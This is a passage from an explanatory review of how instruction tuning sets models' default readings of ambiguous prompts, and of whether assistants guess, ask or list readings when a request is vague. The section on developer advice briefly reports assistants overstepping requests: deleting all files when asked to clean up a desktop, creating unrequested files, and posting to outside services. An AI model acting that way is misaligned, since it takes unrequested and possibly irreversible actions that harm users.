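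Practice of this sort raises $b$, the weight on examples in the odds formula. It can't explain text-davinci-002's stronger preference for entailment over genre, because the examples in those prompts favoured neither task. It wouldn't create a default either, since Tamkin and colleagues trained on both features of each pair equally.

### Familiar tasks

Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 had trained on tasks like theirs, which would explain that preference. A model trained on many examples of a passage and a question followed by the correct answer will predict the correct answer when given another passage and question, even when the label is just a 1 or 0.

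This seems plausible for Google's models, which were tuned on academic datasets, but it is harder to judge for OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the customer prompts in InstructGPT's training data by use. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. About 12% were general questions, 3% questions about a supplied passage, and 4% classification tasks. Entailment would fall under classification, and very few customers are likely to have wanted it.

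Text-davinci-002's gains over davinci were almost identical on BoolQ, where the default is to answer a question, and on MultiNLI, at 35 and 34 points. If practice at the tested task explained the gains, the gain on BoolQ should have been larger. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because both gains also include any effect of the change of base model, and because a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of practice.

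Familiarity with tasks also can't explain the results on AmbiBench, because customers don't ask models to sort sentences into X and Y by whether they mention a hawk or a critic. Practice with ambiguity and familiarity with tasks therefore explain different results, and both explanations could apply to the same model.

### A skewed guess about the task

Familiarity could matter because tuning teaches the model a new skill, or because tuning only changes which existing skill a prompt triggers. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) argues for the second explanation. On this account, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt belongs to, and fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model still has the abilities it seems to have lost, but it no longer infers correctly when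 a prompt requires them.

They first showed this with small models trained on only one kind of arithmetic. Each prompt is a series of pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_i$, and the model has to infer the weights from the pairs and predict $y$ for a new $x$. The weights come from a short fixed list in some prompts and can be anything in the others. To predict well, the model has to infer which kind of prompt it was given, because the best guess differs between the two.

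The researchers pretrained the model on a mixture of prompts, then fine-tuned it only on prompts from the fixed list. It got better at those and worse at the others, and it did worst on prompts that could easily be mistaken for the fixed-list kind. This would be expected if the model had changed its guess about the task. If it had forgotten how to handle free weights, its performance should have fallen more evenly across the other prompts.

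To test the idea further, they used a method they call conjugate prompting. One changes the prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but needs the same ability, and then reverses the change in the answer. In the arithmetic task they multiplied every $y$ by a number $\gamma$ and divided the model's prediction by it afterwards:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{\gamma}\,f\big(x_1,\gamma y_1,\ldots,x_k,\gamma y_k,\,x\big).$$

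Scaling the original weights $w$ to $\gamma w$ leaves the same kind of problem. But the new weights no longer resemble anything on the fixed list, and the model goes back to treating them as free. Some of the lost accuracy returned without changing the model's parameters.

Most instruction-tuning data was in English (over 96% of it in InstructGPT's case, by Ouyang and colleagues' estimate), so translating a prompt into another language makes it less like the tuning data. Kotha and colleagues tested the effect of translation on real language models, using prompts in which the examples implied one task and the final input implied another. Suppose each example copies a line of text in capitals, and the last line to copy is "What is the capital of France?" A model that follows the examples writes the question in capitals, while one that treats the line as a request answers "Paris". Tuned models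 followed the examples less often than their base models did, and the difference shrank when the researchers translated the prompts.

This resembles the moon-landing prompt at the start, where it was unclear whether a line of text was a request. Tuning makes a model more likely to treat such a line as one. Users usually want this, but in the copying task it overrides what the examples show.

This account fits much of the other evidence. It explains how Flan-PaLM could keep using the ordinary meaning of labels after 32 contrary examples, and why Spectrum Tuning recovered most of the lost steerability with so little training. It is also consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that tuned models can describe a distribution they fail to sample from.

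The skewed-guess account explains davinci's results on MultiNLI poorly, because it requires the base model to have the ability already, and none of Si and colleagues' prompts got davinci to judge entailment much above chance. If tuning switched the model from classifying genre to judging entailment by changing its guess about the task, then code-davinci-002 must already have had the ability, and the comparison with davinci is mostly irrelevant.

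Translation also has practical problems as a test. A base model is often worse in other languages too, so a tuned model's scores can fall for reasons unrelated to its guess about the task. Researchers therefore have to compare how much tuning changes the result in each language, as Kotha and colleagues did. Developers also now tune their models in many languages, so French may no longer be far from the tuning data.

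### What the labellers assumed

Ouyang and colleagues left it to their contractors to decide what the unclear prompts in InstructGPT's training data meant. The paper reprints part of the contractors' instructions for judging the models' outputs, including a passage on tasks that a user specifies only through examples. If a prompt gives a series of film reviews with their sentiment, then a last review without it, the contractor can assume that the task is to predict the missing sentiment.

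When every review in a prompt is followed by the word "positive" or "negative", the contractors hardly have to guess the task. But they were learning the habit of finding the one sensible task behind a prompt and judging the answer by it. They were also a small group, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and whatever they found sensible went into the data as the right answer.

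Contractors also shape the data if they skip prompts they can't understand. The remaining prompts then have one evident meaning, which the responses take for granted, so the model sees few ambiguous prompts paired with responses that reflect the ambiguity.

Rating outputs can also turn a mild preference among labellers into a firm one in the model. With the drift penalty from InstructGPT's third step, weighted by $\beta$, the best possible model has a known form. Suppose a prompt has two readings, $A$ and $B$, with one response for each, and that labellers prefer the response to $A$ with probability $p$. If the reward model learns this correctly, the odds of $A$ after training are

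$$\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table starts from a model that is evenly split between the readings.

| Labellers who prefer reading A | Model's share of A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. At the theoretical optimum for that value, even a 60% majority of labellers for one reading would make the model favour it by more than 600 million to one. Real training stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model towards always choosing the majority reading, and the labellers who had the other reading in mind have almost no influence on the result. Direct preference optimisation has the same theoretical optimum, which may be why OLMo-2's answers moved further from their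 targets at that stage.

Text-davinci-002 didn't learn this way, but selecting top-rated outputs has a milder version of the effect. Say that a model writes each reading half the time, and labellers give full marks to 35% of the responses to $A$ and 15% of those to $B$. Then 70% of the top-rated outputs follow $A$. If the next model imitates them and labellers rate its outputs in the same way, the share rises to 84%, and after one more round to 93%. Leike's remark that the outputs came from previously trained models suggests that there may have been more than one round. (How many is unknown, and the percentages are invented.)

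Training on demonstrations can make a model favor one reading more strongly than the demonstrations do. In theory, if 70% of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt follow reading $A$, a model that fits them perfectly will produce $A$ 70% of the time. In practice, a model can produce $A$ more often than that, because each prompt usually comes with only one response and the model is trained on it many times. Ouyang and colleagues went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting responses it hadn't seen, which means it was giving too little probability to other reasonable answers. They accepted this because raters preferred the results of further training.

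The labellers' assumptions can explain where a default comes from and why it becomes more fixed, but they don't explain why text-davinci-002 didn't show the bias towards negation that people appeared to have on AmbiBench. If models simply learned what people find obvious, it would have shown the same bias. The labellers probably never saw a prompt of this kind, and defaults probably pass from people to models only for the kinds of prompt that people labelled.

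### Telling the explanations apart

OLMo-2 would be a good model for separating the four explanations, since its developers have released the whole training pipeline. Anyone with enough computing power could tune the base model again with one thing changed, run it on ambiguous prompts, and compare the results with the explanations' differing predictions.

| Explanation | What to change | Result to expect if it is right |
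|---|---|---|
| Practice with ambiguity | Remove training prompts that contain solved examples | The model learns AmbiBench's rules more slowly, but its default on bare reviews or sentence pairs stays the same |
| Familiar tasks | Remove all entailment and question-answering data | The lean towards entailment and correct answers weakens, while sentiment is unaffected |
| Skewed guess | Keep the usual training and translate the test into a language missing from the tuning data | The default moves back towards the base model's, though the model can still do the customary task when told to |
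| Labellers' assumptions | Have the labellers give unclear prompts the less usual reading | The default reverses on similar prompts |

The second and third rows overlap, because removing a task from the tuning data also removes the pull towards it. Explicitly asking the retuned model to do the missing task separates them. If it judges entailment as well as before when asked, tuning had only been changing its guess about which task was wanted. If its accuracy drops, the tuning data had been teaching the skill.

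Wei and colleagues already did half of the second experiment when they tested copies of FLAN on the kinds of task left out of their training. Nobody seems to have tested which task such a copy would choose when the prompt doesn't specify one.

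## Do today's assistants guess, ask or give several answers when a request is vague?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model could only answer with a label or a translation. An assistant responding to a user can answer the reading that seems most likely, ask which reading the user meant, or answer several readings at once.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", a request that requires the assistant to search a film database. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.

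| Response | What the user gets | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| A guess | One list of films | Nothing if the guess is right, but a wrong list if it isn't |
| A question | "Does the budget apply to both genres?" | An extra exchange before any result |
| Several answers | Two lists, each with the reading it is based on | More to read, and a choice to make |

In SQL, a database query language, the two readings differ only by a pair of brackets. The condition `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` applies the budget to both genres. Without the brackets, the budget restricts only the thrillers, because SQL evaluates AND before OR. Both queries run without an error and return a plausible list, so a user who doesn't read SQL may never notice a wrong guess.

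### How often assistants ask

In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) tested five assistants on short conversations. A typical one introduces a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then the user asks "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, so "it" could be the helicopter or the owl. In an easier version, only the helicopter and the drum appear. The researchers wrote 227 ambiguous conversations and 52 clear ones about eight properties, such as being sweet or made of wood, and machine-translated them into four more languages. Another language model sorted the replies into plain answers, hedged answers ("if you meant the owl..."), clarifying questions and refusals. Its labels matched a human's on 98% of 500 sampled English replies.

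Averaged over all models and languages, 77.7% of replies to the ambiguous conversations were plain answers, but the rate varied widely. In English, GPT-4o gave a plain answer only 29.5% of the time and Qwen3-32B 43.2%. When these two models didn't answer plainly, they mostly hedged. Across the five languages, GPT-4o asked a question in 4.8% of its replies and Qwen3-32B in 8.0%.

A plain answer can explain both why helicopters fly and why owls do, so it isn't necessarily a guess. Ellinger and Groh counted a plain answer as correct if it mentioned both, and a hedged answer as correct if it mentioned at least one. By this measure, GPT-4o was correct in 81.1% of the English conversations. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored below 13% in every language, so it must nearly always have mentioned only one of the two.

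Adding "Respond in simple language" to the question raised the share of plain answers to 97.0%. The user had asked only for a different style, but the models almost stopped acknowledging the ambiguity. Ellinger and Groh worry that people who need simple language, including some with cognitive impairments, would get fewer warnings about ambiguity.

Models that hedge more often aren't necessarily better at detecting ambiguity. Qwen3-32B, one of the two models that hedged most, gave a plain answer in just 69.6% of the clear conversations, where only the helicopter could fly.

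The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation on 1,388 pairs of replies. Each pair set one of the model's own incorrect replies against a better one from another model, which named exactly the things that "it" could refer to. All the pairs were about flying, and the test covered the other seven properties. Correct replies rose from 13.5% to 96.5%. Before the training, 91.8% of the model's replies were plain answers. Afterwards 60.0% were clarifying questions, 36.1% were hedged and only 3.7% were plain answers. (Ellinger and Groh call the earlier version the "base model", but they mean the model before this step, not one without instruction tuning.)

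That score makes the trained model look better than it is. Every clarifying question counts as correct, so a model that replied "What do you mean?" to everything would score 100%. Only 43% of the correct replies named both candidates and nothing else. The comparison also used only ambiguous conversations, so it doesn't test whether the model had begun to ask about the helicopter and the drum as well. A fairly small amount of preference training can evidently turn a model that answers into one that asks, but it is less clear whether this model learned when to ask.

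### Training a model to list the readings

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to give several answers, each with the reading behind it. They started from an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. For each question, the model reasons about what the user might mean and then writes up to five readings with an answer to each. The training is reinforcement learning, with a score that depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

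$$R=\frac{m}{|A|}\ \text{ if it is ambiguous},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|P|}\ \text{ if it is clear}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of the model's answers that match a valid one, $|A|$ is the number of valid answers, and $|P|$ is the number of answers the model gave. On the film question, one correct query scores 0.5 and both score 1, with no penalty for extra readings. On a clear question, a correct answer alone scores 1, but adding an unnecessary alternative halves the score. The training data needs only a list of valid answers, without written-out readings or clarifying questions.

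Their main test used AMBROSIA, the benchmark on which Llama 3-70B nearly always applied such a condition to both parts of a phrase. Recall is the share of valid answers that the model finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are valid. Full coverage is the share of questions for which it finds every valid answer.

| Model and prompt | Recall, ambiguous questions | Full coverage, ambiguous questions | Recall, clear questions | Precision, clear questions |
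|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, one answer requested | 21.2 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, all readings requested | 22.5 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, all readings requested | 46.2 | 18.3 | 74.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, all readings requested | 50.3 | 16.0 | 82.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B after training | 82.4 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |

Asking the small model for every reading hardly improved its recall on ambiguous questions, and it made the model much worse on clear ones. Small Gemma and Llama models did no better, with recall of 21.8% and 17.4%. (In their text, Saparina and Lapata give the range for prompting alone as 13.9% to 22.5%, but the lowest of the three figures in their table is 17.4%.)

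GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, had a recall of about 50%. This is only slightly more than the 45% or so that a model would get by giving exactly one correct answer to each ambiguous question, because these questions have 2.3 valid answers on average and never more than three. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high helped only a little, increasing its full coverage from 8.4% to 16.0%.

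Even when asked the same ambiguous question ten times, the small model never gave answers that covered all the valid readings. Similarly, the tuned Qwen models kept to one reading of the cat phrase over 50 translations. The small model also never asked a clarifying question or mentioned the ambiguity, though the prompt did tell it to respond with a query.

The trained model leads GPT-5.4 partly because it was trained on about 3,400 AMBROSIA questions. AmbiQT, a different set of ambiguous database questions, is a fairer test. On AmbiQT, the trained model covered all the readings of 49.1% of questions, compared with 38.2% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which was only given a prompt. A model trained only to imitate correct responses to AMBROSIA questions fell to 9.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught a more general skill, but a much larger model with a good prompt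 comes fairly close on unfamiliar questions.

Training also requires choosing how readily the model should offer alternatives. AMBROSIA has more than twice as many clear training questions as ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the clear ones by three to one. Without this step, full coverage was 9.2% instead of 74.1%.

The drawback appears on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. On average, only 41% of the trained model's answers to a clear question matched the accepted one, so users would often have to read unnecessary alternatives. Training on the original mix raised this figure to 82% but cut full coverage on the ambiguous questions from 61.0% to 15.5%.

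The researchers also tried clarifying questions, with a language model simulating the users. The untrained small model reached 8.4% full coverage on AMBROSIA when it asked questions without first listing the readings. The trained model, which listed the readings before asking, reached 63.4%, still below the 74.1% from showing the list. Some questions addressed the wrong uncertainty, and the simulated users sometimes left out a reading. Real users might do better because they know what they meant, or worse because they may not understand the question. The researchers didn't ask people which format they preferred. Saparina and Lapata suggest showing the readings as options and letting the user type something else if none fits. This seems sensible when a prompt has a few clear readings, but one like "help me with my essay" could have dozens.

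### Do ratings of single replies reward a guess?

Assistants may guess partly because of how developers collect human preferences. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters usually see the conversation so far and rank possible next replies, as InstructGPT's contractors did. A complete answer looks useful to them even if it rests on an assumption, while the value of a clarifying question depends on a user reply that they never see. In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answer by assuming one meaning of "football".

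Zhang and colleagues propose letting each rater answer the clarifying question, read the model's next response, and judge whether the exchange produced the answer they wanted. Suppose three of four raters mean one kind of football and the fourth means another. A direct answer can satisfy three of them, while a good question can lead to the right answer for all four, so the question ranks higher. If both satisfy the same number, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages needless questions.

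In the experiment, simulated users replaced the raters. The researchers used questions that people had typed into Google, with the answers that different annotators had found. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall, over 1,960 test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
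| Always asks, from imitation alone | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with preferences based on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with preferences based on the whole exchange | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with preferences based on the whole exchange | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging the whole exchange instead of a single reply added between 4.4 and 5.6 points. But in the versions that always ask, both kinds of preference ranked clarifying questions only against each other. The gain therefore shows that rating single replies is a poor way to pick out good questions. Zhang and colleagues speculate that such ratings favour a guess over a question, but this comparison doesn't test that.

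The gains from asking are also partly artificial. F1 rose on unambiguous questions too, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2, although there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user has seen the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't know. The researchers removed replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies can still hint at it.

Ellinger and Groh also suspect that ratings are the cause, and they cite earlier work suggesting that raters favour long answers that cover every possibility. But their results show that preference training doesn't always lead to guessing, because the same kind of training made Llama ask for clarification. If preference training is the cause, the problem is what raters prefer or can see. Neither study compares an assistant with its base model on vague requests, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

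### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Developers also write down how they want their models to treat vague requests. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists a related rule that the assistant should state its assumptions. Users and developers can override this rule because it is only a guideline.

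This wording hardly changed during 2025. OpenAI (2025) used the same example and almost the same instruction in the February version. By October, it had added misalignment, alongside misunderstanding, as a reason an assistant might pursue the wrong goal.

Anthropic's descriptions of its Claude models have changed more. In its 2025 guide *Claude 4 best practices*, Anthropic says it trained these models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones. Customers who liked the extra effort that older models made without being asked might therefore have to request it.

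Opus 4.6, by contrast, tends to create files and features that nobody requested, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Without guidance, it may also delete files or post to outside services. Its successor, Opus 4.7, was more restrained. *Model migration anti patterns*, a checklist for developers, quotes Anthropic's migration guide, which describes Opus 4.7 as reading prompts "more literally and explicitly" than Opus 4.6.

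 i-SCOOP's *How to prompt Claude Opus 4.7 for sharper more predictable results* describes a gain and a loss from that change. Opus 4.7 reliably asks questions first when a user tells it to, which Opus 4.6 often skipped, but it no longer points out problems that the user didn't ask about.

Anthropic similarly describes Opus 4.8 as a model that doesn't infer requests the user didn't make, and counts precision as the benefit. The balance seems to have shifted again with Fable 5, towards more initiative. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends the model for ambiguous work in which it has to determine the next steps, and warns that it occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. These are a developer's descriptions and users' impressions, and none comes with a published test that gives successive versions the same vague requests.

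A model that reads requests literally still has to interpret them. If a programmer writes "can you suggest some changes", current Claude models will sometimes only suggest them, even when the programmer wanted them made. Anthropic offers two opposite instructions that companies can add when they build products on Claude. One is to infer the most useful likely action and proceed, and the other is to give information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for a change. The same request from the same person can therefore lead to edits in one product and only suggestions in another, and the person may never see the instruction that caused the difference.

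Anthropic's advice on when to ask depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be. It suggests telling Fable 5 to pause before destructive or irreversible actions, before real changes in the scope of the work, and when it needs information that only the user has. For a product that answers questions about children's medicines, it suggests telling Claude to ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither. When the model works unattended, Anthropic suggests telling it to go ahead with reversible steps, because a question would halt the work until somebody came back.

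Being more specific helps only up to a point. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* warns that the model will follow very detailed instructions even when a change of course would be better. If the instructions are too vague, the model fills the gaps with industry best practice, which may not suit the task. This default is based on custom, much like the ones in the labelling experiments, but it affects a whole piece of work.

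### When is a question worth asking?

A simple calculation captures much of this advice. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right, $w$ the cost of a wrong guess and $q$ the cost of answering a question. If a question always clears up the ambiguity, asking is better when

$$(1-p)\,w>q.$$

If a question takes half a minute to answer and a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, asking saves time on average only when the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the user can spot the mistake at once and correct it in half a minute, guessing takes no longer than asking, however uncertain the model is. If the mistake would delete somebody's files, even a very small chance of error justifies a question.

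There is a strong case for guessing in ordinary conversation, because almost any request can be read in more than one way. Annotators who looked for other readings of the Google questions that Zhang and colleagues used judged about 56% of them ambiguous. An assistant that asked the user to clarify every ambiguous question would interrupt more than half the time, and the user would usually confirm the obvious reading.

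The main argument for asking is that users may not notice a wrong guess. The user of the film database can't correct a mistake in half a minute if nothing reveals it, so $w$ includes the consequences of whatever they do with the wrong list. The calculation also averages over users, but the same people may mean something unusual in request after request.

A model also needs a decent estimate of $p$ to apply the rule. Zhang and colleagues' Llama 2 model, trained to choose between asking and answering, agreed with human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from choosing at random with the same share of direct answers. They argue that the model was right not to ask for clarification on some ambiguous questions, because it couldn't have used the user's reply. Even so, a model that asks at the wrong times nearly as often as at the right ones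 will annoy people without preventing many errors.

Stating the assumption avoids some of this difficulty, because the model doesn't have to decide whether to interrupt the user with a question. An assistant could put "thrillers with a $20 million budget, and horror films with any budget" above its list of films. The line takes a few seconds to read, and a user who wanted the limit on both genres would see the mistake straight away.
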